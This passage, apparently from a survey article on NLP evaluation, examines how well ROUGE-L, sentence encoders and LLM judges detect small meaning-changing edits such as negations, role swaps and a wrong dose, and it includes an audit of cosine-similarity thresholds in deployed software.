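| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | simple | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | few-shot | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | step-by-step | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | simple | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
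| DeepSeek-V3 | few-shot | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | step-by-step | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

The paper concludes that simple prompts are best at detecting differences. It reports that GPT-4o's average score on changed pairs was 0.19 with the simple prompt, 0.27 with examples and 0.40 with step-by-step reasoning. But only the 0.19 average includes unrelated pairs, which scored 0.00. On the three kinds of pair that all three averages include (negation, antonyms and shuffling), the simple prompt's average is 0.25, hardly better than the 0.27 with examples.

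The few-shot prompt gave the lowest scores for negation with all three judges. Its average is worse mainly because of shuffled text, where GPT-4o's score rose from 0.17 to 0.40. The few-shot prompt is probably the better choice for catching negations without rejecting paraphrases. With GPT-4o, the gap between the average scores for synonyms and negations was 0.50 with the simple prompt, 0.72 with the few-shot prompt and 0.62 with step-by-step reasoning. The few-shot prompt did not help Claude or DeepSeek-V3 with antonyms, as their antonym scores went up.

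The step-by-step prompt raised almost every score, for both changed and unchanged pairs. It would prevent most of GPT-4o's false alarms at a threshold of 0.8 but might cause missed changes at a threshold of 0.4. All three judges date from 2024, so their exact scores are weak evidence of how current models would score.

### Legal reversals and the judge's rubric

*LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) shows how much a scoring rubric can matter. It uses 373 French sentences from two Quebec statutes, each with one small edit that changes its legal force. Replacing *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may"), for example, turns a duty into a permission. Other edits swap the insurer with the insured, multiply an amount by ten, or exchange "before" and "after". The edited sentences overlap with the originals by 93% on average.

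Scores from different measures aren't directly comparable, so Baral calculates how much of its own range each measure uses for the edit:

margin = (score of identical pair − score of edited pair) / (score of identical pair − score of unrelated pair)

A margin of 0 means the edited sentence scores the same as an exact copy of the original, and a margin of 1 means it scores the same as an unrelated sentence. Four sentence encoders had margins between 0.024 and 0.039. An NLI model run in both directions had a margin of 0.67. A DeepSeek judge, rating legal meaning out of ten, averaged 10.00 for identical sentences, 1.06 for unrelated ones and 6.69 for reversed ones, a margin of (10.00 − 6.69)/(10.00 − 1.06) = 0.37. It scored about 14% of the reversed sentences no lower than an exact copy.

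Much of this leniency comes from the judge's rubric, which deducted one point for each legal error. A reversed sentence contains only one error. When Baral removed the list of error types and gave the same model a bare instruction, the margin rose from 0.42 to 0.69 (asking again with an unchanged prompt moved it by 0.002). Under every prompt, the judge treated opposite edits differently. Changing "must" to "may" scored an average of 4.72 out of ten, while the reverse change scored 8.02. A researcher who accepted any score above 7 would therefore typically reject edits that removed a duty but accept edits that added one.

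Baral did not test harmless paraphrases, so the encoders' tiny margins show that their scores barely move when an edit changes the legal meaning, but not whether they move more for a harmless rewording. Baral also points out that the edits resemble the contrasts in NLI training data, so the NLI model may have recognised a familiar pattern. No lawyers rated the edits, although a tenfold change in an amount very likely changes the legal meaning.

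More recent judges can also err in the other direction, by rejecting harmless edits. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) used two judges to check small edits, including harmless control edits. The judge gpt-oss-120b accepted 88–97% of the control edits, while a Qwen judge accepted only 44–72%. The Qwen judge often rejected a synonym swap for making the text less fluent or for changing the property the edit was supposed to leave alone. Cohen's kappa between the two judges' decisions on the edits ranged from 0.06 to 0.55. The check covered fluency as well as content, so not every rejection is a false alarm about meaning. Still, switching judges would greatly change how much data a researcher discards.

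### How close encoders place a negation

Cao took sentence pairs that people had rated on the 0-to-5 similarity scale and negated the first sentence of each pair with a tool from *This Is Not Correct!* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023), an earlier study of negation in evaluation measures. Cao then compared cosines to see whether an encoder placed the first sentence closer to its negation or to its original partner.

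| Human rating of the original pair | Cases where the negation was closer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 99% |
| 3 to 4 | 52% |
| 4 to 5 | 23% |

On average, then, encoders score a sentence and its negation about as similar as a pair that people call roughly equivalent with some important detail missing, and they often do worse. People rated "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as nearly equivalent, at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. The encoder bge-base gave this pair a cosine of 0.88, but gave the first sentence and its negation 0.96. Of the nine encoders that Cao tried on this example, eight scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally.

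Larger and newer encoders can do much better. On Cao's harder test, which mixes negations with antonyms, all-mpnet did no better than guessing (31%), while gte-Qwen2-7B, an encoder built from an LLM, was right 82% of the time. Another encoder built from a 7-billion-parameter LLM scored only 59%, so size doesn't fully explain the improvement.

Only the negations were minimal edits, so shared wording may explain part of the result of the comparison with human ratings. Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, avoid this problem by inserting either "not" or an article such as "the" before a randomly chosen word. Each insertion adds one word, so ROUGE-L gives both the same score, and any difference in cosine similarity must come from which word was inserted.

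Results varied widely between encoders. On short Dutch descriptions of job skills, an encoder from the Dutch group GroNLP separated insertions of "not" from insertions of an extra article, with only 2% overlap between the two score distributions. With FastText, an older method, sentences with "not" stayed closer to the original than sentences with an extra article. An encoder based on MPNet sometimes gave a cosine near −1 after either insertion. Keuren and colleagues blame sensitivity to word position, but all-mpnet, from the same family, averaged 0.88 on negations in the CoNaLa experiment, so a fault in the set-up also seems possible. Random insertion also often produces ungrammatical sentences, which may affect an encoder's scores in ways that have little to do with meaning.

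### Negation compared with other edits

Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, tested five kinds of edit on 29 encoders. Their software first converts a sentence into a graph that records who does what to whom. A rule then changes one part of the graph, and a language model turns the result back into a sentence. "The snake bites the tiger" might become:

- "The snake doesn't bite the tiger" (negation)
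- "The tiger bites the snake" (role swap)
- "The snake bites" (deletion)
- a sentence with an opposite word (antonym)
- "The animal bites the tiger" (more general word)

An encoder fails on an edit if it scores the edited sentence at least as high as a paraphrase. Two people checked 200 edited sentences and agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them.

In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) applied four of these edits to newer encoders, but with a different comparison. They edited an English sentence and checked whether a translation of the original was closer to the original than to the edited version. The figures below are the shares of cases in which the translation was at least as close to the edited version. For the newer encoders, they are averages over 200 languages.

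| Edit | 29 encoders, Li, Michail and colleagues | Multilingual E5-instruct | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | EmbeddingGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 29% | 6% | 12% | 13% |
| Antonym | 31% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Role swap | 21% | 12% | 18% | 24% |
| More general word | 9% | 11% | 17% | 23% |
| Deletion | 10% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Negation was among the hardest edits in the first experiment and the easiest in the second. Better encoders may partly explain this, but the comparison also changed. In the first experiment, the edited sentence had an advantage because it shared more words with the original than the paraphrase did. In the second, both candidates were in English and the translation was in another language, so neither had much advantage in wording. This fits the earlier finding that vectors can contain information about negation that has too little effect on cosine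 similarity when word overlap favors the edited sentence.

*Sentence Smith* shows how strongly shared vocabulary affects embedding similarity. It used paraphrases from PAWS, which kept about 90% of the original's vocabulary, and from ChatGPT, which kept about 40%. The encoder LaBSE ranked the paraphrase above the edit 97% of the time with PAWS paraphrases but only 55% of the time with ChatGPT's. On the ChatGPT set, the best of the 29 encoders, sentence-t5-large, was right 82% of the time, and six had an AUROC below 0.5.

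The low rates for deletions and more general words in the first experiment are misleading. Li, Michail and colleagues kept an edited sentence only if an NLI model classed it as contradicting the original with more than 90% confidence. Ordinary omissions don't contradict anything, so the filter removed most of them. One surviving "deletion" turned "The reason for the crash is not known" into "The reason for the crash was known", which reverses the meaning. When they repeated the test with milder edits that the NLI model classed as neutral, the accuracy of sentence-t5-large fell from 82% to 73%. A lost detail is therefore probably harder for an encoder to detect than the 10% suggests.

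Some of the role swaps have the opposite problem because they are garbled. "Jean-Marc Wenger, who lives in Klingau, found the gold" became "Jean-Marc Klonau a Wenger resident found gold". An encoder could give that sentence a low score without detecting the change in roles.

### Who did what to whom

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, used cleaner role swaps. They wrote 94 simple sentences in which either person could plausibly have done the action, and made four versions of each. ROUGE-L can be worked out by hand for their example, "The lawyer saved the author":

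| Changed sentence | Same roles? | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| The author was saved by the lawyer. | yes | 6/12 = 0.50 |
| The attorney rescued the writer. | yes | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| The author saved the lawyer. | no | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer. | no | 4/12 = 0.33 |

The role swap has the highest ROUGE-L of the four sentences, although it is one of the two in which the wrong person gets saved.

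A group of 120 students, who rated sentence pairs for similarity from 1 to 100, disagreed with that ranking. They rated the passive version well above the role swap, and they rated the role swap no closer to the original than the fourth version, which changed the roles, the words and the grammar together. BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, however, all placed the role swap closer to the original than the passive.

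Denning and colleagues compared the models' internal vectors by cosine similarity, and the result was the same whether they averaged over all the words or used one summary token. These models had been trained only to predict words, not to produce comparable sentence vectors, so an encoder trained for similarity might do better. A second experiment found little information about roles (who did what) in the vectors, even when a classifier searched for it, but found it clearly in some of BERT's attention heads, the components that relate words to each other. This suggests that a model can identify roles even when its vector for the whole sentence hardly reflects them.

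### Which edits each score catches

For ROUGE-L, the formula is the useful evidence because the measured scores on CoNaLa are unreliable. For embedding similarity, there is plenty of data on negation and antonyms but much less on lost details. There is least evidence on judges because most experiments tested only encoders. These experiments provide no data on replaced names for embedding similarity or judges, although *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) tested judges on replaced names inside long documents. In the table, n is the number of words in the original, and "no data" means none of these experiments reports a separate figure.

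| Edit | ROUGE-L, by formula | Embedding similarity | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synonym | (n − 1)/n, same as an antonym | Usually high: 0.79–0.83 | Mostly accepted: 0.72–0.97, depending on judge and prompt, but a strict judge rejected many harmless edits |
| "Not" inserted | 2n/(2n + 1), so missed | Often missed: 0.78–0.88; newer encoders vary | Mostly caught: 0.13–0.39, depending on judge and prompt |
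| One antonym | (n − 1)/n, so missed | Often missed: 0.72–0.77 | Mostly caught, less clearly: 0.25–0.53 |
| Roles swapped | High: 0.60 in the lawyer example | Fooled encoders in 12–24% of cases | No data |
| Active to passive | Lower than a role swap: 0.50 in the lawyer example | Below a role swap in four word-prediction models; no data for similarity encoders | No data |
| More general word | (n − 1)/n, so missed | Fooled encoders in 9–23% of cases | No data |
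| One word deleted | (2n − 2)/(2n − 1), so missed | 10% fooled, but only for deletions that caused a contradiction | No data |
| "Must" to "may" | (n − 1)/n, so missed | Small change, reported only with other legal edits | Partly caught: 4.7 out of 10 |
| "May" to "must" | (n − 1)/n, so missed | Small change, reported only with other legal edits | Often missed: 8.0 out of 10 |
| One name replaced | (n − 1)/n, so missed | No data | No data |
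| Translation into French | Near 0, a false alarm | Varies by encoder: 0.65–0.80 | Varies by judge and prompt: 0.62–0.99 |

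## Single changes inside long responses

Most of the edits in those experiments changed one short sentence, where a single word is a large part of the text. Model responses are usually longer, and a harmful change can be tiny beside everything that stays the same. Here is an invented summary of a hospital letter:

> Mrs Reed had a knee replacement on 3 March and went home two days later. The operation went well and there was no sign of infection. She is allergic to penicillin, so the ward gave her a different antibiotic. She should take 10 mg of the blood thinner once a day for two weeks. She can walk with a stick but should not drive for six weeks. The nurse will remove the clips on 17 March. The physiotherapist will see her every Tuesday. Her next clinic visit is on 14 April. She lives alone, but her son will stay with her. If the leg becomes hot, swollen or painful, she should call the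 ward the same day.

If "10 mg" becomes "100 mg", Mrs Reed takes ten times the intended dose, yet ROUGE-L between the two responses is still 116/117, or 0.991. An LLM judge can compare the two doses directly, but a judge that rates overall similarity also has to weigh one wrong number against nine identical sentences.

### One altered sentence among up to nineteen

*Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* is the most detailed experiment on this problem. The researchers altered one sentence from the middle of a Wikipedia article, placed it among other sentences, and asked a judge to compare the result with an unaltered copy. They varied four things:

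- **Alteration:** inserting "not", swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name, place, language or date with another from the same article.
- **Position:** from 0 to 9 sentences before the altered one and from 0 to 9 after it, which gives 100 layouts.
- **Surrounding text:** sentences from the same article, or from a random article on another subject.
- **Judge:** GPT-4o, three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4.

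There were 3 × 100 × 2 × 7 = 4,200 settings, each with at least 100 pairs of texts. The judges rated similarity from 0 to 100.

All seven judges penalised negations most, replaced names and dates less, and "and/or" swaps least. They also gave higher average scores to longer texts. But they used the scale very differently, as these results for texts with related surroundings show:

| | GPT-4o | Gemma 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
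|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for a lone sentence and its negation | 18 | 18 | 52 |
| Gap between "and/or" swaps and negations | 37 points | 15 points | 5–6 points |
| Largest extra penalty for changes in the first half | 5.3 points | 6.0 points | about 1 point or less |
| Negated pairs scoring 90 or more, 15–19 sentences | 16% | not reported | 99% |

If a score simply reflected the share of unaltered sentences, a ten-sentence text with one altered sentence would get 90. GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini averaged more than that share at every length, and GPT-4o averaged less at nearly every length. A threshold of 90 would therefore probably let the wrong dose through with GPT-5.6 Sol and might stop it with GPT-4o. (The experiment didn't alter doses, so this is a guess from the other alterations.)

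The experiment contains no paraphrases, so we can't use it to decide whether GPT-4o is the better judge or to calculate an AUROC or false alarm rate. GPT-4o may penalize harmless rewording just as much. The data do show that a threshold chosen for one judge can fail badly with another.

The alterations are also noisy. Swapping "and" with "or" doesn't always change the meaning much, and automatically replacing names can produce nonsense, such as making Cleopatra the founder of her own dynasty. The negations always insert "not", so a judge could penalise them based on that word alone.

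For most judges, the position of a change mattered less than the length of the text. GPT-4o and Gemma gave lower scores to changes in the first half of a text, even when it had five sentences or fewer. GPT-4o's scores for an altered first sentence and an altered last sentence could differ by up to 16.5 points. The other judges showed little difference when the surrounding text was related. This position effect is separate from any effect of the order in which the two texts are presented, since the altered sentence is at the same place in both.

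### The rubric's share of the blame

In the experiment's rubric, scores of 76 to 100 are for texts with the same core idea, information, subject and context. The letter with the wrong dose is still about Mrs Reed's knee operation and recovery, so although its information is not quite the same, a judge that gives it 90 is not obviously misusing the scale.

The researchers tried other prompts with Gemma. Negated texts averaged 81 with the standard rubric and 91 without its descriptions of the score bands. They averaged 64 with a rubric adapted from the 0-to-5 similarity scale, which puts more weight on equivalence. But even with that rubric, Gemma placed 75% of the "and/or" swaps in the top level, which is for "completely equivalent" texts.

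Removing the bands also cut Gemma's extra penalty for early negations from 6.0 points to 0.9, so that penalty seems to depend on the combination of judge and prompt. GPT-4o's scores clustered at the edges of the bands, with 78% of its scores for negated texts at 25, 26, 50, 51, 75 or 76. So moving a threshold from 75 to 76 could change many of its decisions.

### Related and unrelated surroundings

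Unrelated surrounding text raised the average score in 19 of the 21 combinations of judge and alteration. The largest rise was 9.7 points, for Gemma with negations. Gemma's and Claude's low scores rose more than their averages. Among negated texts, unrelated surroundings raised the 10th percentile of scores by 30 points for Gemma and 15 points for Claude. Scores from the three GPT-5.6 models moved by 6 points or less across the whole range.

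The results favour the prediction that related sentences make a judge stricter, because they can contradict the altered sentence. In the researchers' example, a negation changes a sentence to mean that Chicago's O'Hare airport is no busier than Midway. That clashes with a passage about O'Hare as an airline hub, but nothing in an article about the film *Goodfellas* contradicts it. Negations are the most likely changes to create a contradiction, and their scores also rose most when the surrounding sentences were unrelated. The researchers had also considered the opposite prediction, that related sentences might make a judge more lenient because it could dismiss one odd sentence among nine consistent ones as a slip.

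Scores could also be higher with unrelated text because a claim about airports is less important to a text about a film, and the rubric gives credit for a shared core idea. The contradiction explanation predicts the same result, so an experiment would need related text that never touches on the altered fact to separate the two.

A coherent context made these judges give an error more weight, but it can hide an error from people. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* cites research on "semantic illusions", in which readers and listeners overlook a change because it fits the surrounding story. Some listeners, for example, didn't notice at first that an inanimate object had replaced the main character. The comparison is loose, because the listeners heard only one version while the judges saw both. A person comparing two printed letters line by line might well spot the changed dose.

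The wrong dose is a worrying case under either explanation. Nothing else in the letter mentions Mrs Reed's dose, so "100 mg" doesn't contradict any other sentence. If judges are strict because of contradictions, they may penalize a single wrong number only lightly.

### Grading an answer and comparing two texts

Some of the best-known evidence against LLM judges comes from tests in which they grade answers rather than compare two texts. To compare two texts, a judge only has to detect that one has 10 mg and the other 100 mg. It doesn't have to determine whether 100 mg is a sensible dose, as it would when grading an answer.

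Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested LLM judges with a checklist called FBI in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. GPT-4-Turbo wrote long answers and then altered them, and people checked the alterations. Of the 2,400 altered answers, 516 were controls with harmless changes. The rest contained 22 kinds of error, such as changing 1987 to 1887, replacing a place name, removing a key fact or spoiling a calculation. On average, the judges missed the drop in quality in more than half of the cases.

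The result depended heavily on what the judge had to compare the answer with. For GPT-4-Turbo:

| Set-up | Factual errors missed | Harmless changes not penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Score one answer and explain the score | 54% | 71% |
| Choose the better of two answers, best prompt | 42% | 72% |
| Score an answer against the original as a reference | 11% | 63% |

A miss means something different in each row. In the top row, it means that the altered answer got the same score as the original; with two answers, that the judge didn't prefer the original; and with a reference, that the altered answer got full marks. A judge that rarely gives full marks will therefore look excellent in the bottom row. For example, Llama 3 70B missed only 1% of factual errors with a reference, but it gave full marks to 13% of the harmless changes.

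GPT-4-Turbo was better at telling harmless changes from factual errors when it had a reference answer. With a reference, it gave full marks to 63% of harmless changes and 11% of factual errors, a gap of 52 points. When it scored one answer alone, the equivalent gap was 17 points. This comparison is rough because the harmless changes cover all kinds of prompt. Checking whether a changed response keeps its meaning is most like the reference set-up, so FBI's headline figure, that judges missed over half of the errors, is too pessimistic for this task.

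Some of the judges' explanations mentioned the error even though the score didn't change. A judge can evidently detect a difference and give it no weight, which is also the problem with the similarity rubric.

### Newer judges and overstated claims

Tests of newer models use different texts, so they can't show how far FBI's miss rates have fallen, but they do show that judges still miss some small changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven mostly small, inexpensive models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The judges graded whether single scientific sentences claimed more than their evidence supported.

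One group of edits widened the scope of a claim, for example from "some patients" to "all patients". Another made a claim more certain without widening it, for example by changing "may help" to "helps". Control edits changed only the wording, clause order or formatting.

Three people judged the effect of each edit. They saw the original and edited sentences in random order, along with the evidence, but did not know which sentence had been edited. Each person chose the sentence that claimed too much, or neither, and quoted the words that went too far. The majority decisions left 246 of the 288 edits meant to overstate a claim and 96 of the 190 controls.

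So many controls dropped out because it is hard to lengthen a sentence without changing its meaning. The model that wrote the edits often padded sentences with phrases like "as is well known", which adds a claim. In the first batch of padded or elaborated sentences, the annotators found that the strength of the claim had changed in 67% of 46 cases. A filter for such phrases reduced this to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed about whether an added description counts as a new claim, and Chen and colleagues dropped both the padded and the elaborated sentences.

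They then gave each judge its own threshold, chosen so that at least 90% of the controls left its verdict unchanged. At those thresholds:

| Edit | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Wording-only controls | 5.5% |
| All overstated claims | 31.9% |
| Wider scope | 38.3% |
| Greater certainty | 26.2% |
| "Some" to "all" and similar | 44.5% |
| Removing "may" and similar | 21.0% |

The paper counts any change of verdict as sensitivity, whichever direction it takes, so the judges' verdicts changed in the direction the annotators chose in at most about a third of cases. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict for 56% of the overstated claims, and Llama 4 Scout for 9%. All seven judges changed their verdicts more often when a claim's scope was widened than when its certainty was increased, although the difference was tiny for Llama.

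These judges were grading a sentence against evidence, so the low rates don't show that they would miss a deleted "may" when comparing two versions. *FACTWASH* (2026) is closer to that comparison. It studied notes that an AI system writes from a source and stores for later, which can record a rumour as fact. The judge saw the source and the note, and had to say whether the note would mislead a later reader. On real notes, it missed 14 of the 20 that a person had flagged, though it raised almost no false alarms. Replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with the larger Claude Sonnet 5 helped but didn't solve the problem.

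The judge's explanation for passing misleading notes was that they kept the "core fact". Twenty notes and one rubric are limited evidence, and the researchers acknowledge that a differently worded rubric might do better. But together with the result for "may", these results suggest that judges are especially likely to accept the loss of a hedge.

### Planted errors and the tolerance for minor changes

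A researcher can test a judge's leniency by adding known errors to texts the judge has already accepted. *Decodability Is Not Validity* did this for the two judges it used to check small edits. Some of the texts were Amazon reviews of 8 to 40 words in which an earlier edit had added or removed a negation or a first-person word. Others were biographies of surgeons and nurses in which an earlier edit had swapped the person's gender. The paper tested each kind of error on 50 texts, and the table gives the share that both judges still accepted.

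| Planted error | Reviews, negation | Reviews, first person | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Opinion reversed, or occupation changed | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Opinion made stronger or weaker | 0.16 | 0.18 | not tested |
| Words garbled | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Minor fact changed | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.52 |

The judges caught nearly all of the gross errors. They often accepted changed facts, partly because the rule rejected an edit only for "major" changes of meaning outside the attributes under study. A judge that detected a change to a minor fact and rated it minor was therefore following instructions. Some of the planted changes were also trivial.

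The figures can't show how often that happened, because a judge that accepted a text may have noticed the change and tolerated it, or missed it. In the first-person reviews, planting a minor error reduced the number of accepted texts only from 46 to 44 out of 50. In the biographies the number fell from 47 to 26, so the judges didn't excuse every error under the rule. Almost all of that fall came from gpt-oss-120b, which accepted 52% of the biographies with a changed fact, while the Qwen judge accepted 94% under the same rule.

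The changes in strength are more informative, because the prompt asked about strength directly and the rule required it to stay the same. On its own, gpt-oss-120b still accepted 58–68% of the reviews with a stronger or weaker opinion, which tolerance for minor changes can't explain. This is possibly because gpt-oss-120b had also written the planted changes, and a model may be bad at spotting its own errors. The pair of judges did well here only because Qwen was much stricter.

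Two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1, later reviewed 100 Amazon edits that both judges had accepted. None of these edits had planted errors. The models marked 12–22% of the negation edits as wrong because the opinion, its strength or a fact had changed, or because the text was broken. Nobody checked these verdicts, and the two models disagreed on 27 of the 100 edits. Still, the results suggest that even two judges together accept a fair number of real changes.

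The word "minor" is a problem for a perturbation study because its meaning depends on what the text is for. A judge might reasonably call a changed number minor in a book review, but an edit of the same size in Mrs Reed's letter could kill her.

### Checking one claim at a time

A claim-by-claim comparison splits one response into short claims and checks each against the other response. One reasonable split of the hospital letter has 20 claims, with every date, dose and frequency in a separate claim.

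| Claim in the original | Changed response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The dose is 10 mg | 100 mg | contradicted |
| She takes it once a day | once a day | supported |
| She takes it for two weeks | two weeks | supported |
| The other 17 claims | the same | supported |

The researcher then tests the claims of the changed response against the original. Together, the two checks apply two-way entailment to one claim at a time. If the changed response left out "for two weeks", only testing the original's claims against the changed response would reveal the omission.

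How the program combines the results matters as much as how it splits the response into claims. If it averages them, the letter scores 19/20, or 0.95, and a longer letter with the same error would score higher. ROUGE-L has the same weakness, but with words instead of claims. If the program instead rejects any response with a failed claim, it rejects the letter for the wrong dose, however long the letter is.

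*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear gain from splitting, but with an averaged score. The researchers took 100 reference answers to questions people had typed into Google and made five versions of each, from a faithful paraphrase to one with most of its facts altered. In their example, the mildest alteration changes the date the Declaration of Independence was adopted from July 4 to August 5, 1776. A good score should fall steadily as errors accumulate, so its correlation with the level of error should be close to −1.

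| Method | Correlation with damage |
|---|---|
| Six judges rating the whole answer against a reference | −0.62 to −0.74 |
| Claims split by an LLM, compared by an NLI model | −0.82 to −0.83 |
| Claims split and compared by GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 |

Llama 3.3 70B reached −0.74 as a judge of whole answers and −0.83 when it only split the text into claims and an NLI model compared them, so the gain doesn't come just from using a stronger LLM. But the test favours methods that count errors, because each step up in damage alters about the same number of additional facts. Gharsallah and colleagues don't report how often each method caught the mildest alteration, which is what matters for a single wrong dose.

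A test of finding individual errors gave a less favourable result. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked four models to list every statement in a summary that its source didn't support. People had marked the errors in about 1,400 summaries. The models were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. The average was 0.55 when the summary was split into claims and 0.60 when the model reasoned freely about the whole summary. Most of the difference came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 0.42 with splitting and 0.57 without. For Llama 3.1 405B, splitting was very slightly better.

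The models caught more faulty summaries when they had to list all the errors than when they answered only whether a summary was consistent. The researchers counted a summary as faulty if the list contained at least one error. Listing errors also led to more false alarms, but F1 improved overall. A researcher could easily adapt this method by asking a judge to list every difference between two responses before deciding which ones matter.

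The models often missed additions that were true, such as when a summary correctly named an asteroid that the source left unnamed. When annotators replaced such details with false ones, GPT-4o caught 88% of them. A true addition still counts as a change in a test of meaning preservation, so the prompt should instruct the judge to check whether the original contains the claim, regardless of whether the claim is true.

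Splitting a response into claims keeps the chance of catching one wrong dose from shrinking as the response gets longer, but each added claim is another chance for a false alarm. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) found that an LLM judged single facts in long answers with 94% accuracy. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 6% of unchanged claims, independently of one another. A faithful 20-claim response would then have only a 29% chance (0.94²⁰) of passing. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of unchanged claims, the chance would be 82%.

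The way claims are matched can add errors. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* tried one prompt in which Gemma turned each text separately into short "subject, relation, object" statements, and a program counted exact matches. Identical texts averaged only 58 out of 100, because Gemma split the same sentence differently each time. It called a ship "the half-built sloop" on one pass and "Stork" on the next. Texts with an altered sentence outscored identical ones of the same length in 37–41% of comparisons, not far from the 50% expected by chance. Checking each claim against the full text of the other response avoids this problem.

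Splitting up the evidence doesn't fully correct poor judgment either. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied judges that called a claim supported or refuted when the evidence was mixed. Having them list the evidence for and against before deciding corrected 42% to 55% of those errors, but it also caused new ones because the judges became more likely to call any evidence mixed.

When a researcher has edited a response directly, a simpler way to limit both problems is to have a program find the sentences that differ and show the judge only those, with enough context to make sense of them. In the hospital letter, the judge would compare the sentence with 10 mg to the one with 100 mg, and the other nine sentences could not dilute the difference or cause false alarms. None of these experiments measured how well this works, and it is little help with regenerated responses, where nearly every sentence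 may be different.

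## An audit of similarity thresholds in deployed software

Some programs compare texts so often that calling an LLM judge each time would be too slow. A semantic cache, for example, stores a chatbot's answers and reuses one when a new question is similar enough to an old one. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) points out that having a judge check each match would add a model call to many requests and use up much of the time the cache saves. Developers therefore often rely on embedding similarity. The program embeds both texts, computes their cosine similarity and accepts the pair if it is above a constant written into the code.

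*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Scott Frias's August 2026 audit, tests how well similarity thresholds work in deployed software. A perturbation study that keeps every pair whose cosine similarity is above a fixed threshold uses the same procedure, so it can fail in the same ways.

### The constants

The audit examined four kinds of program. LlamaIndex and LangChain are toolkits for building software around language models. A drift guard compares a rewritten instruction with the original and flags the rewrite if the meaning seems to have changed.

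| Program | Decision | Cosine needed to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Drift guard in an AI agent system | Is this rewrite still the same instruction? | 0.60 |
| LlamaIndex answer grader | Is this answer correct? | 0.80 |
| Semantic cache | Does this stored answer fit the new question? | 0.80 |
| LangChain redundancy filter | Does this document repeat another one? | 0.95 |

The drift guard measures drift as 1 − cosine and has a threshold of 0.4, so it raises an alarm when the cosine falls below 0.60. LangChain's *EmbeddingsRedundantFilter* has a default threshold of 0.95, according to its documentation, and the source code of GPTCache, a widely used semantic cache, sets the threshold to 0.8.

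Frias also searched public code for similar checks and found 36 candidates. Frias read 11 of them, and nine compared a cosine with a constant. The constants ranged from 0.30 to 0.95. The sample is too small and informal to show how common the practice is, but the wide range is a reason for caution, because a constant means little unless the encoder is known. The drift guard would almost never trigger with those of Cao's encoders that gave even very dissimilar pairs a cosine of at least 0.6.

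### A guard that accepted everything

The drift guard was the only program that Frias audited as deployed, with the encoder it uses in production (nomic-embed-text-v1.5, vectors shortened to 256 numbers). The test had 56 rewrites that break the meaning of an instruction and 15 that keep it. The development set contained 26 meaning-breaking and 5 faithful rewrites. The held-out set contained 30 meaning-breaking and 10 faithful rewrites, written in a separate session with no access to the audit's other texts or code.

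| Rewrites | Number | Range of cosines | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning broken | 56 | 0.832 to 0.9997 | 0 |
| Meaning kept | 15 | 0.869 to 0.993 | 0 |

One held-out instruction was "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". The rewrite began with "Administer" instead, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.9608. If only the verb changed, the ROUGE-L score would be 10/11, or 0.91, which would also pass most thresholds.

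The threshold was clearly too low, since every rewrite scored well above 0.60. But a higher one would have helped very little, because the cosine ranges for changed and same-meaning pairs overlap almost completely. Frias measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of changed pairs that a test rejects and the share of same-meaning pairs that it accepts. A guard that accepts everything scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. Even with the best threshold for each set, chosen after seeing the answers, the drift guard would have reached only 0.573 on the development set and 0.550 on the held-out set.

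The AUROC for each kind of change shows how the guard's encoder ranked the rewrites:

| Change | Development set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation weakened ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Quantity or unit changed | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Constraint deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |

The 0.000 means that every weakened obligation in the development set scored closer to its original than any faithful rewrite did. Each figure comes from few examples, but in both sets the encoder did worst on weakened obligations and changed quantities. The tenfold dose in Mrs Reed's letter is a changed quantity.

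Results for negation, the change people usually worry about with embeddings, were close to chance. A possible reason is that "must" and "should" occur in much the same contexts, as do 10 and 100, so swapping one for the other barely changes the vector. Frias did not test this explanation.

### How shared wording distorts a test

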